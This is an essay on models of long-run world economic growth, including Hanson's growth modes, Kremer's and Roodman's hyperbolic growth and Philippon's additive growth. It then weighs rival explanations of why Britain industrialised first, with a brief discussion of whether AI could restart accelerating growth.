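| Linear growth with breaks | Productivity rises by the same amount each year, and the amount changes at a few dates | Growth rates drift towards zero unless another break comes |

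Growth modes and the accelerating process describe world output, while the linear curve describes productivity in individual countries.

### Hunting, farming and industry

A growth mode is a long period in which world output grows at a roughly constant exponential rate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University found that three modes fit the record of two million years of history well: hunting, farming and industry. The table uses the estimates in his May 2000 draft, with his counts of doublings converted into multiples.

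| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Growth of world output due to the mode | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 480-fold | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 190-fold | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | over 590-fold so far | about 140-fold |

The speed-up for hunting is relative to the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. Hanson included brain growth as a rough guide, though it is not a measure of output.

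His forecast assumes that the next speed-up will resemble one of these. Dividing 6.3 years by each of them gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson gave the example of a mode with a 2.3-week doubling time that first becomes noticeable in 2041. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040.

The date of the next switch is much less certain than its speed. If industry enlarged the economy by as much as hunting or farming did, the switch should have come in 1976 or 1996. The dates move to 2067 and 2075 if we count only the growth that each mode produced while it was dominant. Hanson also considered his timing estimates less reliable than his growth-rate estimates.

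To describe how one mode gives way to the next, he combined the output of the old economy, *x*, with that of the new one, *y*:

world output = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

A large *a* makes the switch sharp, because total output closely follows whichever economy is larger, while a small *a* makes the two blend slowly. Hanson estimated 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. He reasoned that farming replaced hunting because both needed the same land and labour, whereas industry complemented farming. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial techniques improved farming.

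The formula makes the whole economy's growth rate a weighted average of the two modes' rates. On Hanson's estimates, farming's weight took about 2,400 years to rise from 10% to 90%, long enough for the economy to double less than three times at farming's own pace. For industry, the same change takes about 430 years, long enough for nearly 70 doublings at industry's eventual pace. The industrial transition therefore took fewer years but was much smoother relative to the speed of the new mode.

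This also explains how industry can have a doubling time of 6.3 years when world output has never doubled that fast. In the fitted curve, the switch to industry was only half complete in 2020. The curve implies that output would double in about 13 years after 2000, but it took 19. Part of the gap arises because Hanson used DeLong's estimates, which include an extra fourfold rise between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods. A similar allowance after 2000 would shorten the actual doubling to about 16 years, still slower than the curve.

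Hanson also tried adding the growth modes together, which required four modes, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The average error of this simple sum was 1.8%, compared with 1.7% for his preferred version. When he refitted both using only data up to 1900, the simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and the preferred version predicted 22-fold. Output in his data actually grew 37-fold.

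One drawback of the simple sum is that its 58-year mode, which starts in 1730, has no clear meaning and may only be there to smooth the curve. But including it splits the industrial speed-up into a fifteenfold step and a fourfold one, and the next doubling time could then be anything from about 18 days to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) gives a similar range of one month to four years. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, which would be extraordinary but far less so than a doubling every two weeks. The version that forecasts a two-week doubling did worse than the simple sum at predicting the twentieth century.

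The evidence for the hunting mode is even weaker. Hanson had only two population figures for the time before 10,000 BC: about ten thousand people two million years ago, and half a million around 750,000 BC. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that the earlier figure comes from genetic evidence about the breeding population from which people today descend, which may have been only part of the total. He also found an apparent error in the source of the later figure, because the area and population density given there imply 9.65 million people. If that were right, the human population would have shrunk over the following 700,000 years, and steady growth at the hunting rate would describe the period poorly.

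Hanson's account suggests looking for a new growth mode in something small that is growing fast, since the fast-growing part of a mode should exist long before it affects total output. He noticed that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. His candidate for the next such sign was computer hardware, which had doubled in performance every one to two years for decades. But he warned that many things grow faster than the economy for a time, and that almost all of them slow down once the size of the economy limits them.

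### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993 that one process could explain the whole acceleration, without any switch between modes. A larger population has more ideas, and everyone can use the same idea at once, unlike a field or a tool. These ideas improve techniques, which raises output. In a poor society the extra output feeds more children, and the population grows until income per person is back near subsistence. The larger population then has ideas even faster, and the loop repeats.

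Two assumptions turn this loop into an equation. If income per person stays near subsistence, output is proportional to population. If techniques also improve at a rate proportional to population, growth must be proportional to output. A more general version lets the strength of the link vary:

*g* = *aY*^*B*

Here *g* is the growth rate, *Y* is output, and *a* and *B* are constants. If *B* is 0, the growth rate is constant. If *B* is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles. If *B* is 0.5, output has to quadruple for the growth rate to double. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy, which corresponds to a *B* near 1. Kremer's estimates of *B* for population were 1.03 and 1.22, depending on the version of his model.

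Any *B* above zero produces hyperbolic growth, in which output reaches infinity at a finite date. The date follows from a short calculation. Output rises each year by *gY*, or *aY*^(1 + *B*). The quantity *Y*^(−*B*) shrinks as output grows, and its rate of change is

−*B* × *Y*^(−*B*) × *g* = −*aB*

which is constant. *Y*^(−*B*) therefore falls by the same amount every year. Output becomes infinite when it reaches zero, after

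*Y*^(−*B*) / (*aB*) = 1 / (*B* × *g*) years.

Suppose growth is now 1% a year and *B* is 0.5. Output then becomes infinite after 1 / (0.5 × 0.01) = 200 years. It first doubles after about 59 years, then after another 41, 29 and 21, so each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. After 150 years growth has reached only 4% a year. It passes 30% a year, a common threshold for explosive growth, less than seven years before output becomes infinite. A hyperbolic economy can therefore grow at fairly ordinary rates for most of its history.

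Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population in 1960 and found that it became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They apparently chose the exact day as a joke. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, as Open Philanthropy notes in a plain-language account of Roodman's work. Output cannot become infinite either, so such a date is in practice a claim that growth would rise many times over before something missing from the equation stopped it.

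### Roodman's estimate

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how certain such a forecast could be. In this model, a plague or war that changes the size of the economy also changes all its later growth. Earlier researchers had mostly drawn a smooth curve through the data and treated departures from it as errors. Roodman instead added random shocks at every moment and calculated the range of histories that could follow from any starting point. In some simulated histories that start in 10,000 BC, output explodes before 3000 BC, while in others it still has not by AD 5000.

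Using estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman put *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. He had hoped that adding randomness would make an explosion possible rather than inevitable, but the estimated chance of avoiding one was about one in 10^69. This assumes the equation is correct, and his own tests found places where it fails.

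To test the model against the Industrial Revolution, he fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years many times. Only about 5% of the simulations produced as much output by 1820 as the world actually had. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also unusually high, even after he included the growth before each date. Since 1960, output has repeatedly been below the middle of the predicted range. If shocks were independent, as the model assumes, highs and lows should not cluster like this, so the long-run pattern does not explain a change in the nineteenth century and another in the twentieth.

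The formula for the time to infinity shows how much the later slowdown matters. With *B* at 0.55, a date 28 years after 2019 requires growth of about

1 / (0.55 × 28) = 6.5% a year.

World output was growing at roughly 3.5%. The model predicts growth from the size of the economy and gives no extra weight to the latest growth rate, so its forecast starts from a rate almost twice the actual one. Putting 3.5% into the formula moves the date to about 2071. A rate of 2%, closer to recent growth in rich countries, moves it to about 2110.

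The forecast date has also moved later as data has been added. With data only up to 2000, Roodman's method gives a median of 2031, and another 19 years of data delayed it by 16 years. Output per person is even harder to fit. When Roodman applied the model to it, the typical simulated history exploded before 6600 BC, because output per person hardly changed for thousands of years and then rose suddenly.

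According to a passage quoted in *Hyperbolic growth*, world output grew by about 6% a year in 1965 but only about 3.5% a year after it had doubled three more times. With *B* at 0.55, three doublings should have roughly tripled the growth rate, to about 19%. The passage describes the decline as apparently unprecedented and suggests that growth may already have peaked. Although the decline covers only sixty years of a twelve-thousand-year record, output doubled three times in those years, a change that once took millennia, and the data are far better than for any earlier period.

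Roodman does not take infinity literally. He thinks the result shows that an economy whose growth rises with its size is unstable and could collapse as well as explode. In one of his simulations, production uses up natural resources faster than they recover, and output shoots up, then falls to almost nothing.

### Productivity in a straight line

Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, questions an assumption that economists usually make about the modern period. Most textbook models have productivity growing by a constant percentage. Philippon finds that it grows by a constant amount:

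productivity in *t* years = productivity now + *b* × *t*

For the United States, he sets productivity in 1947 at 1 and finds that it has since risen by about 0.0245 a year. That gain amounted to 2.45% growth at first, but only about 1.2% by the late 1980s, when productivity had doubled. On this view, the well-known American productivity slowdown appears only because a constant yearly gain is a shrinking percentage of a rising total.

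A straight line and an exponential curve can both fit the past well, so Philippon compared their forecasts. He fitted each to American productivity from 1947 to 1983 and extended it to 2019. The straight line came close to actual productivity, while the exponential curve went far too high. He then made ten-year forecasts for 23 countries between 1890 and 2019, using only the data available at each date. The straight line did better in every country, and the average error of the exponential forecasts was about 30% larger.

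Output per hour still curves upwards on this account, because higher productivity makes it worthwhile to invest in more equipment. Philippon projects that output per person in the United States will rise by 59% between 2020 and 2060, compared with a doubling in the exponential projection. The annual increase in income grows in both projections, but in the linear one the growth rate slowly falls towards zero.

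However, a single straight line cannot describe the last four centuries. Philippon finds three breaks at which the yearly gain rose: between 1650 and 1700, around 1830, and around 1930. The table gives the new gain as a percentage of productivity at each break.

| Break | Country | Yearly gain after the break |
|---|---|---|
| About 1650 | Britain | 0.35% |
| About 1830 | Britain | 0.82% |
| About 1930 | United States | 3.26% |

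The figures before 1890 are rough because Philippon had no record of hours worked in Britain. He estimated productivity from output per head, using assumptions he called "heroic", so longer working hours could account for some of the early gains. Even so, his estimates weigh against treating the Industrial Revolution as a unique event. The yearly gain rose about fourfold in 1830 and a little over threefold around 1930, and the growth rate was much higher after the second rise. Philippon links the later break to electricity and the internal combustion engine. He calculates that a forecaster following the British data could not have recognised the 1830 break until about 1850.

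The straight line and the exponential curve differ in how much one discovery helps the next. Philippon imagines that the American productivity boom of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier. If growth is exponential, every later gain is proportional to the higher level, so output per hour today would be about twice as high. If growth is linear, the early start would add about 10% to productivity and 15% to output. He finds the doubling implausible.

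To explain the breaks, he suggests that productivity rises by the usual amount in most years, but that each year there is about a 0.5 to 1% chance that a new general-purpose technology resets that amount in proportion to the level productivity has reached. This implies a 22% to 39% chance of at least one break in fifty years, though these figures are rough because they are based on only three breaks. The linear curve therefore predicts slowing growth most of the time but does not rule out a sudden rise.

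Philippon compared the straight line only with an exponential curve, and did not test growth modes or hyperbolic growth. His results are good evidence against projecting today's percentage growth rate far into the future. They are weaker evidence against much faster growth later, because his historical data contain breaks that no one could have predicted from the earlier line.

### Whether the early data can settle it

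Hanson's modes and Kremer's loop both describe an enormous rise in the world's growth rate. They differ on whether growth was already speeding up between the spread of farming and about 1500. If it was, the Industrial Revolution may have been one stage in a long acceleration. If the growth rate was roughly steady, something about the economy changed a few centuries ago, and a further rise would need another such change.

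Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined the claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He concluded that the population figures for most of this period are too poor to support it. When he fitted Kremer's equation to the figures up to 1700, he got a range for *B* of about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes the constant growth of a single mode. The data after 1500 do not help much, because a change spread over a few centuries could fit either account. Population growth in those centuries also rose because of the arrival of maize and potatoes from the Americas, which no general law of growth would have predicted.

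Estimates of past world population and output are less reliable than they look. Published population estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman explains that researchers have largely copied and adjusted one another's figures. A database he used for error ranges allows 25% either way for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. Estimates of world output before 1500 are mostly population estimates multiplied by a guess at income per head, so they provide little separate evidence.

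Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. The curve reaches infinity for any *B* above zero, even if growth is not proportional to output, and his own estimate of *B* was 0.55. He also objected to judging curves by eye, arguing that without a stated model of the errors, any curve can be said to fit because every miss can be counted as error. He accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, as his own test on 1820 suggests. But he did not think this made an explosion less likely, because Hanson's modes also lead to one if each new mode is a hundred times faster and arrives sooner.

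Roodman's check on data quality does not fully answer Garfinkel. Roodman lowered all the estimates by their error margins, then raised them all, and the median date moved only to 2050 or 2043. But moving every figure in the same direction keeps the curve fairly smooth, so the check does not show what would happen if some estimates were too high and others too low. Such mixed errors could hide a break or create a false one.

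Christiano used a simpler calculation to defend the long acceleration. World output grew about fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. If it had grown at that rate since 10,000 BC, it would have increased about 13,000-fold by AD 1. Nobody thinks it grew by nearly that much, so growth must have been slower before then. He acknowledged that the argument depends heavily on the estimate for AD 1. If output only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase over the earlier period, which is quite plausible. An error of that size is well within the 75% range.

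Christiano also doubted that historians could identify the causes of separate revolutions before they knew when growth had risen. Farming is the easiest case, because the food that people grow can increase much faster than the food they find, so total growth should pick up once farming supplies a large share. Garfinkel had gathered radiocarbon evidence of population surges in different regions, which researchers often linked to the start of intensive agriculture. Christiano suspected that researchers sometimes identified when intensive agriculture began by looking for the surge. For the industrial transition, Garfinkel could point to changes in energy, transport, education, finance and research, but Christiano thought such a long list made a sudden break less likely, because several causes that change at different times should produce a gradual acceleration unless something ties them together.

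Garfinkel's argument about the early data is more convincing. If one population estimate can decide whether growth accelerated before 1500, those data cannot support a date for the next explosion. Christiano's more modest claim still holds, however. He argued that growth has changed too much for anyone to assume that the future will resemble the last century, not that history makes an explosion probable. A series of revolutions supports his claim as well as a smooth acceleration does. Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* likewise observes that even if history is a series of separate modes, a faster one might still be possible.

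### Richer people, fewer children

Kremer's loop stopped working as he described when richer people began to have fewer children. Birth rates had started to fall in industrial countries by the late nineteenth century, and the world average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. A leading explanation is that new technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. Extra output still paid for research and equipment but no longer led people to have more children.

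Charles Jones included this change in a 2001 model, which he fitted to population and income since 25,000 BC. In his model, the number of children and the pace of invention both depend on the economy. New ideas also become harder to find, so if technology doubles while the population stays the same, technology grows about 30% more slowly. A growing population can offset this, so such models can produce growth that accelerates while higher income raises population, then holds steady, then slows once the population stops growing.

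Roodman's equations show how much depends on whether population responds to output. In his illustrative version, capital, population and education each have a weight of 0.3 in production, and a fixed supply of natural resources has the remaining 0.1:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.3 × *P*^0.3 × *H*^0.3

*A* is technology, *K* is capital, *P* is population and *H* is education. Technology improves when people spend part of their output on research, and its growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*φ* − 1) × *Y*. The exponent *φ* measures how past progress affects new research. Roodman estimated it at about −3 from American data for 1930 to 2015, so each 1% rise in technology makes a given amount of research spending about 3% less productive.

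If capital, population and education all keep pace with output, their combined weight is 0.9, and output rises with the tenth power of technology. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to

*A*^(−3 − 1 + 10) = *A*^6

so progress speeds up even though research is getting harder. If population stays fixed, the combined weight of the inputs that keep pace is only 0.6, and output rises with *A*^2.5. The growth rate becomes proportional to

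*A*^(−3 − 1 + 2.5) = *A*^(−1.5)

and progress slows down. On these numbers, the fall in birth rates is enough to turn an accelerating economy into a slowing one.

AI could restore the link between output and the number of workers if it did the work of people. A firm or government cannot turn extra output directly into more adult workers, but it could spend that output on more computers to run AI systems. Those systems would produce more output and, if they could do research, more ideas. Counting AI systems, the number of workers would again grow with the economy, and much faster than a human population can. Tom Davidson argues in a report for Open Philanthropy that there is a plausible economic case for expecting sufficiently advanced AI to cause explosive growth.

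The same equations give a threshold for how much work AI would have to take over. With *φ* at −3, growth accelerates only if the inputs that keep pace with output have a combined weight above 0.75. Capital and education account for 0.6, so AI would have to account for more than half of labour's 0.3. This threshold depends on weights that Roodman chose for illustration, on a single estimate of how quickly research gets harder, and on the form of the equation, which lets plentiful inputs make up for scarce ones. If some of the remaining human work were essential and hard to replace, AI could do far more than half of all work without causing growth to accelerate.

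The loop also cannot predict when such AI will arrive, because the equation contains no information about how close anyone is to building it. Roodman's date of 2047 comes from a curve fitted mostly to centuries in which more output meant more people. That has not been true for several generations, and the curve has overestimated growth since 1960. If AI made labour expand with output again, growth could accelerate as the equation describes.

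## One case and several possible causes

Equations that link growth to the size of the economy leave out everything particular to Britain, so they cannot explain why growth took off there first. Population cannot explain it either, since in 1750 China had about 200 million people and England had six million. Historians have found many things that set Britain apart around 1760, including high wages, cheap coal, skilled mechanics, a parliament that controlled taxation, and colonies across the Atlantic.

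The Industrial Revolution started only once, and the proposed causes all came before it, so its time and place fit each explanation about equally well. The choice matters because each explanation implies different conditions for a repeat. If expensive labour drove the change, a second one could come whenever machines cost less than workers. If it required a particular political settlement, better machines might not be enough to start another.

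### High wages and cheap coal

Robert Allen argues that British employers had more to gain from machines than employers elsewhere. He compared wages with the cost of a basket of bare necessities. According to a summary of his book on the blog The Roots of Progress, labourers in London and Amsterdam earned about four times the cost of the basket, while those in Vienna, Delhi and Beijing earned little more than its cost. Britain also had cheap coal, which Amsterdam lacked. A machine that used capital and coal in place of labour could therefore be profitable in Britain but lose money elsewhere, so inventors had more reason to spend years developing one in Britain.

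Allen tested this on the spinning jenny. He assumed that a woman spun for about 100 days a year, that the jenny tripled her daily output, that it lasted ten years, and that its yearly upkeep cost a tenth of its price. The table restates his calculations in days of a spinner's wages.

| | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a jenny | 134 | 311 |
| Labour saved per year | 67 | 67 |
| Upkeep per year | 13 | 31 |
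| Net saving per year | 53 | 36 |
| Yearly return | 38% | 2.5% |

The return *r* is the interest rate at which ten years of savings are worth exactly the price of the machine:

price = net saving × (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−10)) / *r*

Based on these figures, a jenny was worth buying for a British spinner, but a French spinner would have done better to invest her money elsewhere. Allen found that the jenny would have lost money in India.

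The French result depends on what the spinner does with the time the jenny saves her. Allen assumed she would make the same amount of yarn in a third of the time. If she instead worked her usual 100 days and sold three times as much yarn at the old price, she would earn an extra 200 days' wages a year, and the French return would rise to about 54%. Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese raised this objection in 2011. It is fair for the first few buyers, but yarn prices would fall as more spinners bought jennies.

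In *Spinning the industrial revolution* (2019), Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider disputed Allen's figure of 6.25 pence a day for British spinners' wages. They collected records of what women and children earned by spinning from the late sixteenth century onwards, and found that pay was low and rose little before the jenny and the water frame appeared. They concluded that high wages cannot have been the reason for mechanising spinning. If spinners earned 4 pence a day, the jenny cost 210 days' wages and returned about 17% a year. That return is still far above Allen's figure for France, so lower British wages do not by themselves overturn his comparison. But the comparison is not reliable until French spinners' wages have had the same scrutiny.

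High wages may also reflect more productive workers. Arthur Young, an English writer on farming who travelled through France, remarked in 1790 that labour is usually cheapest where it seems most expensive. If a British worker earned twice as much as a French one and produced twice as much, her employer had no extra reason to replace her with a machine.

If Allen is right, a second transition needs machines whose cost falls below the wages of the people they replace, but no new kind of science or government. It should begin where labour is expensive and energy is cheap. The cost of having an AI system do a job, compared with the wage for that job, would be a better guide to when a transition is coming than any test of the system's abilities.

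### Useful knowledge and skilled hands

Joel Mokyr received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for identifying the conditions for sustained growth through technological progress. He distinguishes between knowing why something works and knowing how to do it. Craftsmen before the eighteenth century often had good methods but little idea why they worked, so they could not tell which changes would improve them, and progress soon stalled. In his account, eighteenth-century Europeans increasingly shared both kinds of knowledge through books, letters and societies. Britain's advantage was its large number of skilled artisans, who could turn a sketch into a working machine and then improve it.

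Morgan Kelly, Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda tested this in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (2023) by examining which features of English counties in the 1760s predicted their industry in the 1830s. Industry grew most in counties with low wages and many people skilled in mechanical trades, while literacy, banks and closeness to coal predicted little. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2015) also studied 85 French departments in the late 1820s. The best predictor of industrial employment there was the height of the population, which they treat as a sign of physical and mental capability. Access to water power also mattered, and access to markets mattered somewhat less.

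The finding about low wages counts against Allen's argument but does not refute it. Wages in Britain as a whole could have been high enough to make machines worth inventing, even if mill-owners built in the counties where wages were lowest. Comparing counties also cannot show whether something they all shared, such as parliament, patent law or wars, caused the Industrial Revolution.

The first spinning machines do not seem to have needed much knowledge. Hargreaves was a weaver with no scientific training, and the historian Samuel Lilley thought the early inventions were technically so simple that they must have been responses to new opportunities. France also had plenty of science. Mokyr's explanation works better for the later improvements to the mule, which brought most of the gain in spinning and were the kind of work skilled artisans excelled at.

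On this view, cheaper labour alone would produce a burst of growth that ends when people run out of improvements to make. A lasting acceleration would require a change in how people find and spread knowledge. An AI system that answered customers' letters would not cause that change, however many jobs it took over, but a system that could work out why an experiment had failed might.

### The settlement of 1688

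In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that political change came first. The Stuart kings had forced subjects to lend them money and delayed repayment. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxes and borrowing, so the Crown could no longer easily break its promises, and people became more willing to lend. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on new long-term government loans fell from as much as 14% in the early 1690s to 3% by the end of the 1730s. North and Weingast reasoned that a government unable to seize its lenders' money could not easily seize anyone else's, which made it safer to invest in trade and industry.

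The evidence for this last step is thin. Safer property should have lowered the return on private land and capital, but Gregory Clark found no change in it after 1688. The timing is also a problem. Bouscasse and colleagues date the start of productivity growth to about 1600, even before the Civil War of the 1640s, and suggest looking at earlier changes such as printing, the Reformation, the decline of feudalism and the expansion of trade. In *Dating the Great Divergence*, the sociologist Jack Goldstone (2021) cites an analysis by Crafts and Terence Mills in which growth of output per head jumps in 1663, also before 1688.

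These dates suggest that the settlement did not start growth, though it may have helped growth continue. Bouscasse and colleagues' model assumes a single growth rate from 1600 to 1800, so it would not show a modest increase after 1688. If such institutions matter, the next transition will depend partly on whether investors trust governments not to seize the gains, and two countries with the same technology could have very different results.

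### Coal and colonies

In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Kenneth Pomeranz compared England with the Yangzi delta, the richest part of China. He argued that the two were about equally prosperous until late in the eighteenth century and that both were running short of land. In his account, England escaped this shortage through two pieces of luck. Its coal lay close to water transport and skilled craftsmen, while China's main deposits were in the north-west, far from the delta. The Americas also supplied England with cotton, sugar and timber that it would otherwise have had to replace using its own land. Pomeranz estimated that replacing the American cotton Britain used in 1830 with wool would have taken more than 23 million acres of pasture, well over half the area of England and Wales.

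By 1830, however, enslaved people in the United States grew most of that cotton, and the country had been independent for almost fifty years. A country could therefore ease a shortage of land by buying crops grown on land it did not rule, although British colonial rule had helped to create the American plantations.

The claim of equal prosperity has also weakened. Broadberry (2020), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, estimates that the richest part of Europe pulled ahead of the Yangzi delta early in the eighteenth century and was well ahead by 1800. The exact date is uncertain because he assumed that the ratio of the delta's income to China's was the same in all earlier years as in the 1820s. He adds that Pomeranz himself now accepts an eighteenth-century date.

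An earlier gap in incomes makes it less likely that coal and colonies alone separated two otherwise similar economies, but England may still have needed them to keep growing. If Pomeranz is right that it did, the lesson is discouraging for forecasters, because a society can have good markets and clever inventors and still stagnate until something relieves its main shortage.

### Whether Britain was simply lucky

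Allen, Mokyr, North and Weingast, and Pomeranz all look for something that Britain had and other countries lacked. Crafts (1975), in *Industrial Revolution in England and France*, a working paper that he published in 1977, questioned whether this search could succeed. He took the decisive events to be the inventions of the jenny and the water frame and imagined explaining their date with a regression:

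*Y* = *a* + *b*₁*X*₁ + … + *b*ₙ*X*ₙ + *e*

*Y* is the date of the breakthrough, each *X* is a possible cause, each *b* is the size of that cause's effect, and *e* is everything else, including chance. With a single observation, nobody can estimate any of the effects. Historians might even have the sign of some effects wrong, so a feature they praise because England had it might have held England back.

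If chance played a part, the weaker competitor can win a race that is run only once. Crafts compared England industrialising before France to a 1930s football match in which Walsall, much the weaker team, knocked Arsenal out of the FA Cup. French inventors came close to the spinning jenny at least twice in the 1740s and 1750s, and France granted more patents than England before 1750.

| | France 1700 | France 1780 | Britain 1700 | Britain 1780 |
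|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population (millions) | 19.2 | 25.6 | 6.9 | 9.0 |
| Cotton used (million lb) | 0.5 | 11 | 1.1 | 7.4 |
| Iron output (thousand tons) | 22 | 135 | 15 | 60 |
| Farm output (1700 = 100) | 100 | 155 | 100 | 126 |
| Industrial output (1700 = 100) | 100 | 454 | 100 | 197 |
| Total production (1700 = 100) | 100 | 169 | 100 | 167 |
| Income per head (1700 = 100) | 100 | 127 | 100 | 129 |

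Income per head rose at almost the same rate in both countries. But the figure for French industry is hard to believe. If total production consists of farming and industry, industry must have been only 5% of it in France in 1700, against 58% in Britain. In 1780, Britain also had nearly twice as much cotton and about a quarter more iron per person. France was a serious competitor, but the table does not show that the two countries were equal.

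Rostow replied to Crafts in 1978 in a short comment called *No Random Walk*. He had argued earlier, in a passage Crafts quotes, that Britain stood out for the scale of its inventive effort and the number of entrepreneurs who put inventions to use. A country with many more people searching for inventions should find more of them, and Britain had several successes.

A simple calculation shows what each man got right. Suppose that Britain has a small chance *b* of making a breakthrough in any year and France a small chance *f*. The chance that Britain gets there first is

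*b* / (*b* + *f*).

If Britain was three times as likely as France to succeed in any given year, it would come first 75% of the time, and if France was three times as likely, Britain would still come first 25% of the time. Crafts was right that a British win proves little, but he went too far in saying that it allows no inference about the odds. A British win is three times as likely if Britain was the favourite, so someone who began by thinking the two cases equally likely should end up 75% confident that it was.

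Now suppose there were three races, for cotton, steam and iron, and Britain won them all.

| | Britain wins one race | Wins three separate races | Wins three when the first winner takes each later race 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain three times as likely | 75% | 42% | 61% |
| France three times as likely | 25% | 1.6% | 20% |
| Ratio | 3 | 27 | 3 |

Three separate wins are much stronger evidence than one and would raise the undecided person's confidence to 96%. This supports Rostow. But Crafts had pointed out that an early success can greatly raise the chance of later ones. The last column shows that if the first win largely decides the others, two more wins add no evidence.

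The truth lies between these cases. The mule grew directly out of the jenny and the water frame, but Watt's condenser did not depend on either. Hindsight also affects which inventions people count. French chemists developed chlorine bleaching and a way to make soda from salt, and counting both as French wins would cut the ratio from 27 to 3. Britain was probably the most likely country to industrialise first, but not by a wide enough margin to suggest that each of its peculiarities was a cause.

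In *Why England?*, Voigtländer and Voth (2006) simulated the race many times, roughly as Crafts had suggested. In their model, a country's chance of escaping a land-bound economy depends on its birth and death rates, its capital stock and some luck. France industrialised faster than Britain in less than 25% of the runs, and eighteenth-century China had hardly any chance. However, the repeated runs do not add evidence, because Voigtländer and Voth fitted the model to the British economy, and its probabilities are only as reliable as its account of that one actual case.

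Crafts separated the question of why England industrialised first from the question of why anyone industrialised in the eighteenth century. Suppose Britain and France each had a 2% chance of a breakthrough every year. Each would be equally likely to get there first, and there would be about a 98% chance that at least one succeeded within a century. The second question matters more for forecasting, and a search for what made Britain special could fail to answer it if the important conditions were common to much of Europe.

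### Bursts of growth that faded

One way to get more cases is to include earlier periods of fast growth. In the Journal of World History (2002), Goldstone called these periods "efflorescences". In an efflorescence, techniques improve while population and living standards rise, but the growth stops after a few decades. His examples include classical Athens, Song China, the Baghdad caliphate, Renaissance Italy and the Dutch Republic.

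The Dutch figures are the most detailed. Goldstone reports that output per head in Holland, the richest Dutch province, rose by about 56% between the 1540s and the 1590s, while the population grew by 37%. Better ships, windmills, drained land and cheap peat for fuel contributed, as did the wars that ruined Antwerp and left Dutch merchants in control of the Baltic trade. The growth then stopped, and in the first years of the nineteenth century output per head was only 4.4% higher than in the 1590s.

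During its burst of growth, Holland's output per head rose by about 0.9% a year, faster than Britain's in the first half of the nineteenth century. Speed therefore did not distinguish Holland's burst, which faded, from Britain's, which lasted. People in Britain noticed the change as it happened. Mokyr, in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, quotes the merchant Patrick Colquhoun, who wrote in 1814 that the progress of manufacturing was almost beyond belief. But nobody in 1815 could have known whether that progress would continue.

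Broadberry objects that Goldstone treats two different patterns as one. In Song and Ming China, income per head rose and later fell back, leaving no lasting gain, whereas in Holland and Britain it rose and then stayed on a plateau until the next rise. On this reading, Holland was closer to an early stage of modern growth than to Song China. Edwards (2013), in *Economic Revolution*, claims by contrast that Song China began an economic revolution almost a thousand years before England. He counts China as a second case by defining a slower, premodern type of revolution that did not rely on science. But a definition broad enough to include Song China leaves out lasting growth, which is what needs explaining.

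Efflorescences add no successes to the sample, but they help rule out single causes. Holland had high wages, secure public debt, representative government and an overseas empire, and its growth still stopped, so none of these can have been enough by itself. Song ironmasters were already smelting with coke, so coal was not enough either. This evidence cannot rule out combinations of causes. Allen's explanation, for example, requires both high wages and cheap coal, and Holland had only high wages. Holland also had fewer than a million people, which may have been too few to support a large industry.

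Goldstone's own explanation is one such combination. He thinks modern growth required fossil-fuel engines, experimental science, and craftsmen and entrepreneurs who understood its basic principles, and that these were unlikely to come together anywhere but Britain. This may be true, but he chose the list knowing that Britain had succeeded, and anyone can make a list fit a single country by adding enough conditions.

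Goldstone's 2021 list has seven efflorescences, or golden ages, all of which faded. Britain's lasted, which makes one success in eight. This count is rough, because the list contains only the golden ages that historians remember, and nobody has counted cases by a fixed rule. Still, it suggests that a decade or two of fast growth from AI would be weak evidence of a permanent change.

### Countries that copied

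Belgium, France, the United States, Germany and Japan all industrialised after Britain and learned from it, so they are not independent cases. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English mill, built machines of Arkwright's type from memory in Rhode Island in 1790. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, was building spinning machines in what is now Belgium by about 1800. Britain tried to stop such transfers by banning the export of most textile machinery until 1843, but without much success.

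A statistical test needs cases that do not influence each other. Once one country has shown that cotton can be spun by machine and has trained thousands of mechanics, another country's success is no longer evidence of how likely it was to invent the machines itself. Crafts thought that adding the later industrialisers to his regression would not solve its problems. There would still be few countries and many possible causes, and features such as good schools, banks and secure property tend to occur together, so their effects would be almost impossible to separate.

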